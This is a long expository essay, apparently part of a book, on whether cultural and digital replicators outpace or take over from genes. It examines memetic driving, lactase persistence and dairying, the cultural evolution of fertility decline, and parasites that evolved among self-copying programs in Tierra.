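Blackmore thinks memes steered the evolution of the human brain through memetic driving, a process she describes in four steps in *The Meme Machine* (1999).

1. Some early humans become able to imitate. They copy useful things, such as ways of making tools or fire, so good imitators leave more offspring and genes for imitation spread.
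2. People gain most by copying those with the best skills, who tend to be the best imitators. They also gain by choosing them as mates, since their children may inherit the ability.
3. Whatever memes happen to be popular now determine which abilities pay. If a song or a way of painting the body spreads, people who can copy it well gain status and mates, even if the song or the paint is useless.
4. Genes for brains that copy such memes well become more common. Better brains then allow more demanding memes to spread, and the process repeats.

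Blackmore's main example is brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and its size makes birth dangerous. Suppose a gene for a larger brain that is better at copying reduces the number of offspring its carriers have by 5%, while the useful skills they learn with it add 3%. The gene should die out, but if skill at copying popular songs also attracts mates and adds another 4%, it spreads.

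Her other example is language. A spoken message can reach many listeners at once, distinct words survive copying better than a continuous range of sounds, and combining words greatly increases the number of possible messages. Memes with these features would have spread and displaced others. People who could hear, remember and produce them would have had an advantage, so genes for those abilities would then have spread too.

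The ordinary explanation is that large brains and language evolved because learning from others helps people survive. Waring and Wood cite models in which the benefits of storing useful knowledge could have tripled the size of the human brain, and comparisons between species that support them. These comparisons don't distinguish this explanation from memetic driving, since both predict that species that learn more from one another will have bigger brains. Better evidence for memetic driving would be that people who excelled at copying useless fashions had more children in many different societies, or that the ability to imitate kept improving after the useful skills it brought no longer made up for its drawbacks. Even then, biologists would have to rule out ordinary sexual selection, which can favour displays that make survival harder, even in animals that don't imitate. Memetic driving also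 requires that memes changed first and genes followed.

The archaeological record gives little support to Blackmore's hypothesis. Waring and Wood report that stone tools stayed nearly the same for almost two million years while human brains grew considerably. They infer that the limits of human brains were holding culture back. Memes could still have been competing as songs and gestures, but these leave no trace, which makes the hypothesis harder to test.

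The faster memes replace one another, the less any one of them can affect how human genes evolve, because selection on genes needs many generations to have much effect. A song that is popular for ten years cannot favour genes for singing that song. It can only add to a lasting advantage for people who are good at copying songs in general.

### Dairying and lactase

Dairying is the best-documented case of a lasting cultural practice having a specific effect on human evolution. Babies make lactase, an enzyme that splits the milk sugar lactose into two sugars that the gut can absorb. Most people make much less of it after early childhood. If they drink milk as adults, some undigested lactose reaches the colon, where bacteria ferment it, often causing pain, bloating and diarrhoea.

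Adults who keep making the enzyme are called lactase persistent. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* explains that most lactase-persistent Europeans have one changed DNA letter about 14,000 letters from the lactase gene, and that a copy from one parent is enough. In Germany and Austria, 71–80% of people have at least one copy. The same stretch of DNA contains four other changes linked to lactase persistence in Arab and African populations. Similar changes became common in separate populations, which suggests that something in their way of life made the ability useful.

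In *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) noted that the European variant was very rare or absent among the first farmers of central Europe, and that it was unlikely to be an advantage without fresh milk. In the usual account, dairying and the variant then reinforced each other. People who could digest milk had more children, and their descendants relied more on milk, which strengthened selection for the variant.

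Evershed and colleagues (2022) tested this account in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, using 6,899 samples of animal fat from ancient pottery and DNA from nearly 1,800 ancient people. If the account were right, the variant should have spread fastest where and when people used the most milk. But people across most of Europe used milk from the beginning of farming, when almost no adults could digest lactose. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant did not become common until about 2000 BC. A model in which selection rose and fell with the amount of milk fat in the pottery explained the variant's spread no better than one with constant selection.

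Modern evidence also fits poorly with the usual account. Among about 333,000 British people, 92% of those without lactase persistence drank mainly cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The genetic variant for lactase persistence had no meaningful effect on how long people lived or how many children they had.

Evershed and colleagues suggested that milk was dangerous mainly to people who were already starving or ill. Diarrhoea, only a nuisance to a healthy adult, can kill a malnourished one, and famine would have driven people to drink fresh milk. Infectious disease could also have made the loss of fluid more dangerous. To test these ideas, the team used population swings as a sign of famine and settlement density as a sign of exposure to disease. The DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed the population swings than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable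 if it followed settlement density.

These ratios show that both models fit the data better than constant selection does, but not that famine or disease was the cause. A model based on sunlight also fit better, which is consistent with an older theory that milk helped northerners who lacked vitamin D. The milk measure is also limited, because fat in a pot shows that it held milk or a milk product, but not how much lactose people consumed. They may have made cheese, which contains less lactose than milk.

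Even so, milk is a necessary part of the explanation, because famine would not have favoured the variant in people who had no milk to drink. Dairying therefore influenced human genetic evolution, but the strength of its effect seems to have depended on conditions that dairying alone did not create.

Dairying changed human genes because it persisted for thousands of years, not because it changed quickly. Evershed and colleagues estimate selection of 1.1–1.7% per 28-year generation in Europe and western Asia as a whole. At 1.4%, a variant carried on 10% of chromosomes needs about 4,400 years to reach 50%. If people had given up dairying after ten generations, the variant would have risen only from 10% to about 11.3%.

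*Fatty acid specific δ13C values reveal earliest Mediterranean cheese production* reports that people on the Adriatic coast were making cheese about 7,200 years ago, some 500 years before the earliest known carrier of the lactase persistence variant. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that cheese and yogurt contain less lactose than milk, so people who don't make lactase can eat more of them. In Callaway (2022), *How Humans' Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*, a researcher points to the Mongolian steppe, where dairying is widespread although lactose tolerance has never been common. One cultural practice can therefore change selection on genes in one place, while another makes the genetic change less necessary elsewhere.

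### Is culture taking over from genes?

Waring and Wood call the second effect cultural pre-emption. When culture solves a problem first, selection has less opportunity to solve it through genes. They cite a model by the biologist Kevin Laland in which cultural evolution, if it is fast enough, slows genetic evolution in this way. Speed matters most in this part of their argument.

Many of their examples come from medicine. Caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died in childbirth, so genes that make birth difficult are now more likely to reach the next generation. A daughter born by caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself. People who depend on such help partly resemble Spiegelman's RNA, which could lose the genes for anything the experimenters supplied, but the RNA copied faster without those genes, while people gain nothing from a difficult birth.

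Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, divide their proposed transition from genetic to cultural inheritance into three stages. In the first, genes evolve the capacity for culture. In the second, genes and culture evolve together to the benefit of both, as with brain size and dairying. In the third, culture solves problems before genes can respond. They think humans recently entered the third stage but are far from completing it.

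They base their expectation on the breeder's equation, arguing that culture can do better than genes on all three of its terms. People can pass on what they learn within seconds, while a human generation takes decades. Teachers can correct mistakes, which makes learners resemble them more closely and so raises heritability. Learners can also choose to copy the most successful people, which increases the selection differential. This shows that culture can adapt faster than genes, but not that it usually has, since people can pass on a bad idea just as quickly.

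To track the transition, Waring and Wood propose two indices. One measures how much of the variation in people's traits culture explains:

T_P = C / (C + G)

C is the share of the variation explained by culture, and G is the share explained by genes. If culture explains 30% and genes explain 50%, T_P is 0.375. They expect T_P to approach 1 as the transition proceeds. The other index is the share of differences in reproductive success that comes from differences between groups.

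T_P measures how much culture explains differences between people, not how much people depend on culture, so it could fall just as a cultural adaptation becomes universal. Suppose clean water prevents a disease that would otherwise kill many children. If half of a country's villages have clean water, culture explains some of the differences in survival. Once every village has it, culture explains none of them, and T_P falls, even though every child now depends on the water supply. Waring and Wood themselves say that genes still play an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits.

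Waring and Wood's theory also predicts that the unit that evolves will shift from individuals to groups. Hospitals, schools and armies belong to groups, so as people come to depend on them, competition between groups should matter more. Earlier critics doubted that humans could complete this shift. The biologist Stephen Stearns argued that migration and trade keep human groups too mixed for strong genetic selection between them, and Szathmáry called the groups' structure "too transitory". Waring and Wood reply that the relevant differences between groups are cultural; a country can absorb immigrants and still keep its laws and language.

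This reply answers the objection about genetic mixing, but not the psychologist Selin Kesebir's objection that people belong to several groups at once. Someone may belong to a nation, a religion and a company, and a practice that helps one of these groups can harm another. Waring and Wood allow for overlapping groups and admit that it is hard to predict which kind will matter most. This makes the theory difficult to test, because almost any successful organisation could count as evidence for it.

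Their examples also don't fully support their conclusion. They show that culture has changed selection on genes and sometimes weakened it. Most of them involve no conflict between culture and genes. A caesarean, for example, helps the genes of both mother and child. Weaker selection also allows more genetic variation to build up, so it does not stop genes from evolving. The examples are good evidence that culture steers genetic evolution, but not that it displaces genes, which a completed transition would involve.

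### The leash

The biologists Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson took the opposite view in 1981, concluding that natural selection on genes keeps culture "on a leash". Culture needs brains that can learn, and genes influence what brains find easy to learn, pleasant or frightening. If a way of learning led people to adopt habits that left them with far fewer descendants, the genes behind it would become rare. On this view, culture can change quickly, but only within limits set by genes.

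Waring and Wood found little evidence for the leash outside early human evolution, and conclude that if genes hold the leash, culture is now "dragging them straight off the trail". Their best example of the leash is the unchanging stone tools of that early period. They also mention that languages tend to acquire words for black and white first, then red, then yellow or green, probably because of how human vision works. That limits the order in which colour words appear, but not how many a language can have.

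Genes could limit the content of culture less directly. A legume feeds the bacteria in its root nodules if they supply nitrogen, whatever else they do. Human emotions could work similarly by rewarding food, safety, status and sex, so that people drop most habits that leave them with less of these. The constraining force that Lambert and colleagues found might be an example if people's taste is partly genetic, though taste can also come from culture.

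A filter like this has to be strong, as the genes' veto had to be in Bull and colleagues' simulation. It also has to favor habits that increase the number of surviving children. A habit can satisfy hunger or the desire for status without having that effect, and the fall in birth rates in rich countries is the hardest case for Lumsden and Wilson to explain.

Abandoning culture entirely would also reduce people's chances of passing on their genes. Davison and colleagues (2021) point out that the cultural system is older than the individuals who maintain it and depend on it to survive. Genes that protected people from harmful customs by making them poor learners would also deprive them of language, cooking and tools. Natural selection should therefore favour people who learn selectively, but only as far as they can tell which customs are harmful.

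### Do people copy ideas?

According to the takeover claim, memes are replicators that compete to be copied, whether or not this helps the people who carry them. Blackmore supports this with Steije Hofhuis and Maarten Boudry's analysis of witch-hunts. European witch trials killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people. In the German city of Trier, the trials were expensive, did not enrich the persecutors and harmed the whole community. Hofhuis and Boudry argue that beliefs about witches had evolved in ways that helped them spread. For example, torturers who believed that witches met in secret had a reason to demand more names, and each new confession seemed to confirm the belief.

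If this is right, it is an example of premise 4, that variations can help the new replicator and harm the old one. Nobody in Trier benefited, but that does not prove it, because frightened people can also do great damage by mistake. Hofhuis and Boudry looked for more persuasive evidence, that some versions of the belief spread more than others because of such features.

Three groups of critics deny that memes are replicators, and their objections affect the takeover claim in different ways.

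Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich study culture with mathematical models borrowed from genetics, but they argue that culture can evolve without accurate copying of separate units. Suppose a village has two ways of tying a net, and everyone uses the old one. In each generation, learners copy one randomly chosen adult, but 10% of the time they end up with the other method. After ten generations, only 55% use the old method, and the tradition is nearly lost. If learners instead watch five adults and copy the majority, with the same 10% error rate, the old method's share settles at about 89%, so the population preserves its tradition even though individuals copy no more accurately.

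This objection leaves most of the takeover argument intact but changes the explanation of who benefits. Natural selection needs inherited variation, and in culture the population supplies it even when individual learners are unreliable. Culture can still evolve quickly and favour habits that harm genes, as Boyd and Richerson accept. But they think people evolved the capacity for culture because it usually helped their genes, and that harmful customs are a side effect of a useful way of learning.

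The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more damaging objection in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000). He argued that people mostly reconstruct ideas instead of copying them. If each person in a chain redraws the previous person's meaningless scribble from memory, the scribble soon changes beyond recognition. A five-pointed star survives largely because people already know what one looks like, so each person recognises it and draws a new one, correcting the previous person's mistakes.

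If this is typical, variations may not last long enough for selection to act on them. Suppose each singer unconsciously moves an unusual tune 20% of the way back towards a familiar one. After ten singers, only 11% of the difference remains. People's shared mental tendencies would then explain more about culture than competition between memes does. Where those tendencies come from genes, Sperber's objection also strengthens the case that genes keep culture on a leash.

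Henrich and Boyd replied that minds can have several such stable points. If people turn every story about illness into one about either germs or witches, these two versions behave much like separate variants, and selection can favour one over the other. Having several stable states also allowed the networks in Vasas and colleagues' simulations to evolve. The range of variation would be small, however, so fast copying would soon exhaust it.

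People also pass on some culture with little reconstruction. Waring and Wood give an error rate of 11% for messages that people copied on a social network. They contrast it with 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ errors per letter per year in human DNA, but the 11% is the share of whole messages that were altered, not an error rate per letter. At the per-generation rate used earlier, a copy of three billion letters of human DNA contains about 36 new errors. By the error-threshold formula, a message that people copy accurately 89% of the time can persist if it spreads 12% faster than its altered versions. Some written messages are therefore copied accurately enough to be treated as replicators, but this doesn't settle the question for skills and beliefs.

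The psychologist Liane Gabora argued in *Ideas are not replicators but minds are* (2004) that an idea lacks instructions for copying itself. She proposed that what evolves is a person's whole network of connected ideas. Each idea can bring others to mind, so the network maintains and repairs itself, much as an autocatalytic set of molecules does. Children build their own networks from pieces they pick up from other people.

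On this view, it is hard to say what would take over from genes. A mind belongs to one person and usually shares that person's interest in staying alive, so it is not a newcomer that uses a brain to spread to other brains. Memes could not conflict with genes as Dawkins's doctrine of celibacy does, although a mind could still pursue goals that leave its owner childless. Chemists ask how much variation an autocatalytic set can pass on, and the same question applies to the network in Gabora's proposal.

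Blackmore answers critics of memes by defining a meme as whatever people copy, accurately or not. Memes exist by this definition, but it doesn't establish whether selection among them explains what people do. Selection could be the explanation for a printed text, because readers can copy it without understanding it. Sperber's explanation may be better for a skill that each learner works out again with a teacher's help. The takeover claim is therefore strongest for the parts of culture that people copy most exactly, which are not necessarily the parts that have most affected human genes.

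### The four questions

1. *Was the winner adapting faster, and by how much?* Probably, but the measurements are of change, not adaptation. Artefacts changed about six times as fast as animals over 1,000 years and about 35 to 40 times as fast per generation. Cheese-making also spread thousands of years before the European lactase variant became common.

2. *What did it come to control?* Dairying steered human genes by changing which variants were useful. Memetic driving would be steering too, if it happened. Medicine has weakened some of the selection on genes, but culture has not displaced them.

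3. *Was speed the cause, or was it fidelity, range of variation, foresight or dependence?* Speed explains how culture can solve a problem before genes do. It does not explain the effect of dairying, which came from the persistence of the practice. Foresight helps people choose and improve their practices, and dependence makes it costly for genes to produce people who don't learn from others.

4. *What did the slower side do in return?* Several populations evolved the ability to digest milk, which made the new practice safer for them. Genes may also limit culture through tastes and emotions, but nobody has shown how many harmful customs these keep out.

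## Small families: culture against genetic reproduction

Dairying changed which human genes spread, but it didn't require anyone to have fewer children. The worldwide fall in birth rates is a better test of whether culture can override genes, because people who choose small families usually pass on fewer copies of their genes. Dawkins imagined a doctrine of celibacy spreading even though its followers have no children. If cultural traits cause people to choose small families and spread anyway, they do the same thing on a far larger scale.

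### How far birth rates have fallen

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates applied throughout her childbearing years. The world average was almost 5 in 1950, according to bne IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). The United Nations (2024) puts it at 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024, and projects 2.23 for 2026.

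That is close to replacement, the rate at which a population keeps its size in the long run. Replacement is about 2.1 in countries where few children die, and about 2.20 for the world as a whole. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world may already have fallen below it. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their estimate of at most 2.19 for 2026, though they admit that the gap between this and replacement is within measurement error. Very low rates are no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025 Mexico's rate was about 1.5 and Iran's about 1.35, while Colombia's was barely above 1 and Thailand's was only 0.87. If Thailand's rate lasted and nobody moved in or out, each generation would be about 40% as large as the one before.

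Biologists expect animals to reproduce more when resources are more abundant, as *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* points out, but birth rates fell while living standards rose. In the historical declines, wealthier people in technologically advanced countries cut their family size first. Until then, wealthy people had usually had more children than poor people, but afterwards this difference disappeared or reversed.

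Lower child mortality explains part of the fall in births. A couple needs six births to raise three children to adulthood if half of all children die, but only three if nearly all survive. But lower mortality can't explain why people who could afford to raise four children have one or two.

### How a trait that reduces family size can spread

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews models in which people learn from peers and teachers as well as from their parents. Boyd and Richerson, for example, distinguish biological parents from "cultural parents", who pass their values on to other people's children. Teachers are cultural parents to hundreds of children. People compete hard for such positions, and those who delay having children have more time for the education and work needed to get them. The values of those who succeed are then more visible than the values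 of people who spent those years raising a family.

Suppose that 10 women in a population of 1,000 are determined to finish a long education before having children, and so have one daughter each, while the other women have two. (Counting only women keeps the arithmetic simple.) If all daughters take after their mothers, the next generation has 1,990 women, 10 of whom have the trait, so its share has halved from 1% to 0.5%. But if each woman with the trait also persuades two daughters of other women to do the same, 30 women in the next generation have the trait, and its share rises to 1.5%. If each persuades nine, the share rises to 5%.

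While the trait is rare, it spreads if

daughters who keep the trait + outsiders won over > daughters of a woman without the trait

Each woman with the trait therefore has to win over more outsiders than the number of daughters she forgoes because of it. That number is one here, and would be two under a doctrine of celibacy. As the trait spreads, fewer outsiders remain, but each woman also has to win over fewer of them, because the average family the trait competes with is smaller.

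A gene could not spread this way, because it can reach the next generation only through its carriers' children or those of their relatives. A cultural trait can also spread between unrelated people, as transmissible cancers spread between unrelated animals. People may also copy a successful person's education or career, rather than their family size, and have small families as a by-product.

Colleran reviews models that suggest when this second route matters most. In one, by Jeremy Kendal and colleagues, a preference for contraception spreads even when natural selection strongly favours large families, provided that people learn a lot from peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. Higher average education makes this easier. In another, by Lesley Newson and colleagues, relatives encourage one another to have children slightly more than strangers do. That small difference is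 enough to preserve large families where people mix mainly with relatives, but migration, schools and jobs bring people into contact with non-relatives.

Most of these models assume that high-status people have fewer children, so they explain the spread of small families better than their origin. Competition for prestige may explain the origin, but the models do not show that it does.

### Do people copy small families?

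*Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2014) examined 22 high-fertility communities in Poland. Families became smaller and more alike as a community's average education rose, and this average had a larger effect than a woman's own education. Less educated women had fewer children than expected if they lived among more educated neighbours. Neither individual characteristics nor the community's economic modernisation predicted this pattern. If education reduced fertility only by changing a woman's own prospects, her neighbours' education should make little difference. Copying would produce the pattern, but the researchers did not decide who lived where, and women who want small families may prefer certain communities.

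Public Discourse (2019) describes an economic study that traces the start of Britain's fertility decline to a much-publicised court case about birth control. A sudden change after a public argument is hard to explain by wages or mortality, which change gradually. But the publicity may have taught people how to limit their families rather than persuaded them to want smaller ones. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that fertility is also more alike in areas that are close together or have similar languages, as we would expect if ideas about family size spread through conversation.

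Other studies are less favourable. Colleran reports that studies of social networks have had mixed results, with the clearest signs of copying in populations where the decline is well advanced. She also cites Mary Shenk and colleagues, who compared rival models and found stronger support for economic explanations.

### Other explanations

Small families might benefit genes in the long run if parents with fewer children can give each a better start. A couple with four children who each have two will have eight grandchildren. A couple with two children matches this only if each child has four. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the idea on about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants. Those with small families had descendants of higher social status, but not more descendants.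 A study in New Mexico found that the number of grandchildren rose almost in proportion to the number of children. Colleran concludes that there is no evidence yet that small families catch up in later generations.

Economists emphasise the cost of raising children. When good jobs require long schooling, preparing a child for one costs more, and a parent who stays at home gives up more income. Educated people might therefore have fewer children even if they never copied anyone. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (2025) finds that countries with more education, higher incomes and lower mortality tend to have lower fertility. But within countries over the past 60 years, bigger improvements in these measures were only weakly associated with bigger falls in fertility. The paper argues that marriage and inheritance customs, together with spreading norms, help to explain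 the difference. The economic explanation also overlaps with the cultural one, since people created the schools and labour markets that make children expensive.

Many evolutionary psychologists think instead that human genes have not caught up with modern conditions. For most of human history, people who sought sex and status also had children, so selection did not favor a separate desire for a particular number of children. Contraception broke that link, and two centuries, or about seven generations, is too little time for genes to respond. This explanation depends on the speed of cultural change, but it doesn't require cultural traits to compete to be copied. It also can't be the whole explanation, because people have to want fewer children as well as be able to prevent births. Many of the declines relied heavily on withdrawal, which needs no technology, and in sub-Saharan Africa people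 who use contraception often have more children than those who don't.

On all these accounts except the first, genes lose copies. The accounts differ on whether anything else gains copies. If people limit their families because children are expensive, small families may simply suit the people who choose them. For Dawkins's takeover to occur, traits that reduce childbearing must spread better because they free time and attention for passing those traits on. The Polish study is evidence of copying, but it doesn't show that having a small family made people more likely to be copied.

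### Will natural selection reverse the decline?

People who want large families even in modern conditions have more children. If those children inherit the preference, it should become more common. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled this process. In their model, people inherit a preference from their parents, through genes or upbringing, and copy a lifestyle from others. At first, 80% would prefer a small-family lifestyle, but nobody has one to copy. Once such a lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly and fertility falls. The minority who prefer large families then have more children in each generation, until their descendants dominate and fertility recovers.

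In a second version, children resemble their parents less closely and have several preferences that affect family size. A person whose parents resisted one small-family lifestyle may find the next one attractive, and low fertility can persist as long as new such lifestyles keep appearing. The outcome therefore depends on whether culture produces new lifestyles faster than selection builds up resistance to the old ones.

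Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, made a numerical forecast. United Nations forecasters assume that after a country's decline, its fertility varies around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation:

fₜ₊₁ = fₜ + (h²/g) × (θₜ − fₜ)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the family that a child belongs to. θ is larger than f because large families contain more of the children. If half of women have one child and half have three, f is 2, but three of every four children belong to a family of three, so θ is 2.5. Collins and Page set the heritability, h², at 0.3, the middle of the range from twin and family studies. They used five-year steps, six to a generation, so g is 6.

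They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births occur independently at a constant average rate. In this distribution θ is always f + 1, so fertility rises by 0.3/6, or 0.05 children, every five years, whatever its current level. Seventeen such steps raise Europe's rate from about 1.6 in 2010–15 to 2.45. The full simulation gave 2.46 for Europe in 2095–2100, compared with 1.83 under the United Nations' method. For the world it gave 2.21 instead of 1.82, and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion.

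Only random variation can make fertility fall in this equation. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that it implies constantly rising fertility in countries that have completed the decline, which has not happened over the past half-century. Heritability describes differences between people living under similar conditions, and a change in those conditions can shift the average for everyone. Collins and Page themselves cite a study of Danish twins in which the heritability of fertility among women was close to zero before the decline but reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it, so fertility fell even while it was highly heritable.

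Collins and Page acknowledge that their forecast assumes no new lifestyles or other shocks will reduce fertility. They argue that new shocks may have less effect, because the growing part of the population consists of people who kept having children despite contraception, careers and high incomes. So far there is little sign of a recovery. First Things' *Fertility Is Going to Go Up* reports that Collins and Oliver Richards proposed in an earlier paper that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad increase. The United Nations has since cut its projection of the world's population in 2100, from 11.21 billion in its 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in 2024. The genetic argument could still be right, since cultural changes could easily hide a rise of 0.1 children per decade.

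### Can high-fertility groups keep their children?

Arenberg and colleagues also show why one group with large families need not rescue the population as a whole. Suppose that women in the group have F daughters on average, that a share p of those daughters keep the group's way of life, and that nobody joins from outside. The group shrinks if

p × F < 1

If women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters stay in the group, each generation is 96% as large as the last without newcomers. Newcomers may not be enough to prevent decline. In one of Arenberg and colleagues' examples, other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters join the high-fertility group. The whole population still eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, even though daughters tend to resemble their mothers.

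Defection is a much weaker objection where families are very large. Old Order Anabaptists, such as the Amish, often have high fertility while living in a low-fertility country. If women in such a group average three daughters, the group grows as long as more than a third of the daughters stay. If 80% stay, it grows 2.4-fold per generation. At that rate, a group that began as one person in a thousand would outnumber everyone else after eight generations if the rest of the population stayed the same size.

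But few groups are likely to keep such high fertility for eight generations. Arenberg and colleagues looked at the number of children women had by age 30 in 48 mostly developing countries, and found it falling in 46. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women, defined by region, religion, education, and rural or urban residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. If even the most fertile groups fall below replacement, selection between groups can slow the population's decline but not stop it.

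### A genetic response or a cultural one?

A recovery led by the Amish could be genetic or cultural, because Amish children inherit both genes and a way of life, and either could keep families large. If the way of life is the cause, then culture passed from parents to children has outcompeted culture passed between peers. Genes would benefit, because they and this kind of culture are passed on through the same children, but they would not have evolved any defence against the culture of small families.

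Many forecasts rely on the resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes, but this resemblance can't separate genetic from cultural influences, and it isn't always stable. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds a positive link in 46 populations from 28 countries, but no continued increase in the link. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that the link in France weakened by half between women born in the late 1920s and those born in the 1960s.

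Twin studies are better evidence for genes, because identical twins share more of their genes than other twins do. In most of these studies of low-fertility populations, genes account for more of the variation in fertility than the family environment that siblings share. This makes a genetic response possible, but it doesn't show that one has begun to raise fertility. People who leave a high-fertility group could provide a further test. If their grandchildren, brought up with other norms, still had unusually large families, genes would be the more likely cause.

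### The four questions

1. *Was the winner adapting faster, and by how much?* Culture at least changed faster. World fertility has fallen by about one child per 30 years since 1950, while Collins and Page's equation predicts a genetic recovery of 0.3 children per generation. Culture's lead is modest by this measure, because selection acts unusually directly on family size.

2. *What did it come to control?* Reproductive behaviour, which is steering. Where people spend time and money on gaining and passing on status instead of raising children, it is also capture. There is no displacement.

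3. *Was speed the cause, or was it fidelity, range of variation, foresight or dependence?* The route of transmission matters most, and it is a matter of dependence. A trait that passes between peers does not depend on its carriers' own children, although it does need somebody's. Speed helps, because one person can influence many others within a lifetime and new lifestyles can appear before selection responds to old ones. Foresight matters too, since people limit their families deliberately and often for their own benefit.

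4. *What did the slower side do in return?* Selection probably favours people who have large families in modern conditions, but nobody has shown that this has raised any country's fertility. The clearest resistance comes from religious communities that keep most of their children, and it may be entirely cultural.

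## Self-copying computer programs

Researchers can write the first self-copying program themselves, store its descendants and repeat the whole history under different conditions, whereas those who study family size have to infer from incomplete records what people copied and from whom. Self-copying programs have also spread on ordinary computers for four decades without the computer owners' permission. But the programs that evolve by themselves have mostly run in closed simulations, while those on real machines have depended on people to improve them.

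### How programs live and die in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer he designed so that programs could evolve in it. Its memory, which he called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Each program occupies a block of memory and has its own simulated processor, which runs some of the program's instructions each turn. Other programs can read and run the code in that block but cannot write to it.

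When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. Each new program joins the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes the one at the top. Programs move up the queue when their instructions fail, so faulty ones tend to die sooner. Tierra also flips bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Ray set no other goal, so a program's success depends only on how many copies it leaves.

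He started the soup with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. It finds markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. A copying routine, which has its own marker, then fills the block one instruction at a time. The whole process takes a little over 800 steps. Programs find markers by searching the surrounding memory for a matching pattern, and this search can extend into a neighbour's code.

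### Parasites and the hosts that exploited them

Flipping one bit in the ancestor can turn the marker for its copying routine into the marker for the program's end. A program with this mutation calculates its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lack the copying routine and cannot multiply alone. But they can copy themselves by running the routine of a neighbour within a few hundred instructions. They are then parasites, with little more than half as much code to copy as their hosts. They do not damage their hosts directly, but they compete with them for memory.

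When hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copying routine within their search distance. Their failed searches count as errors and move them up the reaper's queue. The parasites decline, the hosts recover, and the cycle repeats. The limit on search distance helps protect hosts, as droplets did in the RNA experiments.

Some hosts of 79 instructions also evolved resistance to the parasite. When Ray put one parasite between two of these hosts, it multiplied briefly and then disappeared. Resistant hosts dominated some soups for long periods, although parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame their resistance.

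Other hosts exploited the parasites. One differed from the ancestor in 19 of its 80 instructions. When a parasite runs this host's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's. The processor then makes copies of the host from then on. Ray called such hosts hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites extinct. Here the program with more code to copy diverts the resources of the one with less, which is the opposite of what the takeover argument predicts. It can do so because the parasite depends on the host's copying routine.

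The programs "kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told the University of Delaware Messenger. With the parasites gone, closely related hyper-parasites filled the soup, and some evolved into programs of 61 instructions that could copy themselves only when next to others like them. Programs of 27 instructions then lodged between them and took control of the processor as it passed from one to the next.

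Tierra is good evidence that parasites arise easily and that hosts can defeat them. It is weaker evidence about speed of adaptation, because hosts and parasites mutated at the same rate per instruction, and the parasites' advantage was faster copying.

### Why evolution in Tierra levelled off

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured whether Tierra's programs became more complex. His measure is roughly the number of instructions that, if changed, would alter how the program interacts with others. Over a run of six billion steps, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70. A 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion steps scored only 34, so most of its code made no difference to its behaviour.

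Standish reports the usual explanation, that the programs soon exhausted a simple environment. Tierra has 32 kinds of instruction, so there are 32⁸⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, possible programs of the ancestor's length, which is easily enough for unlimited heredity. But programs compete only for memory and processor time, and few of the possible programs would do anything new that helped them get either. Avida, a similar system, gives extra processor time to programs that solve arithmetic problems, and complexity has increased there. Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* likewise stresses that the design of the environment and of the interactions within it matters, as well as the design of the programs. Standish also cautions that his run was not especially long.

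Copying errors also limited some of the longer programs. Ray did not lower the mutation rate as programs grew, and two communities died out soon after their dominant programs reached 700 to 1,400 instructions. A copy of a 1,000-instruction program contains 0.4 to 1 errors on average, compared with at most 0.08 in a copy of the ancestor. Ray suggested that the longer genomes "may simply have 'melted'", as the error threshold would predict.

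### Replicators from random code

Tierra began with a working replicator, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) investigated in *Computational Life* whether replicators could arise from random code. They started with a soup of 131,072 strings, each made of 64 random characters, and treated each string as a program. In the simple language they used, only ten of the 256 possible characters are instructions. These let a program change its own characters and copy them from one place to another.

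In each round, or epoch, the computer joins the programs in random pairs, runs each pair as a single program, then separates the halves and returns them to the soup. No rule rewards copying. To detect a takeover by self-copying programs, the team compressed the soup with ordinary software, since a soup full of copies shrinks much more than random text, which barely compresses.

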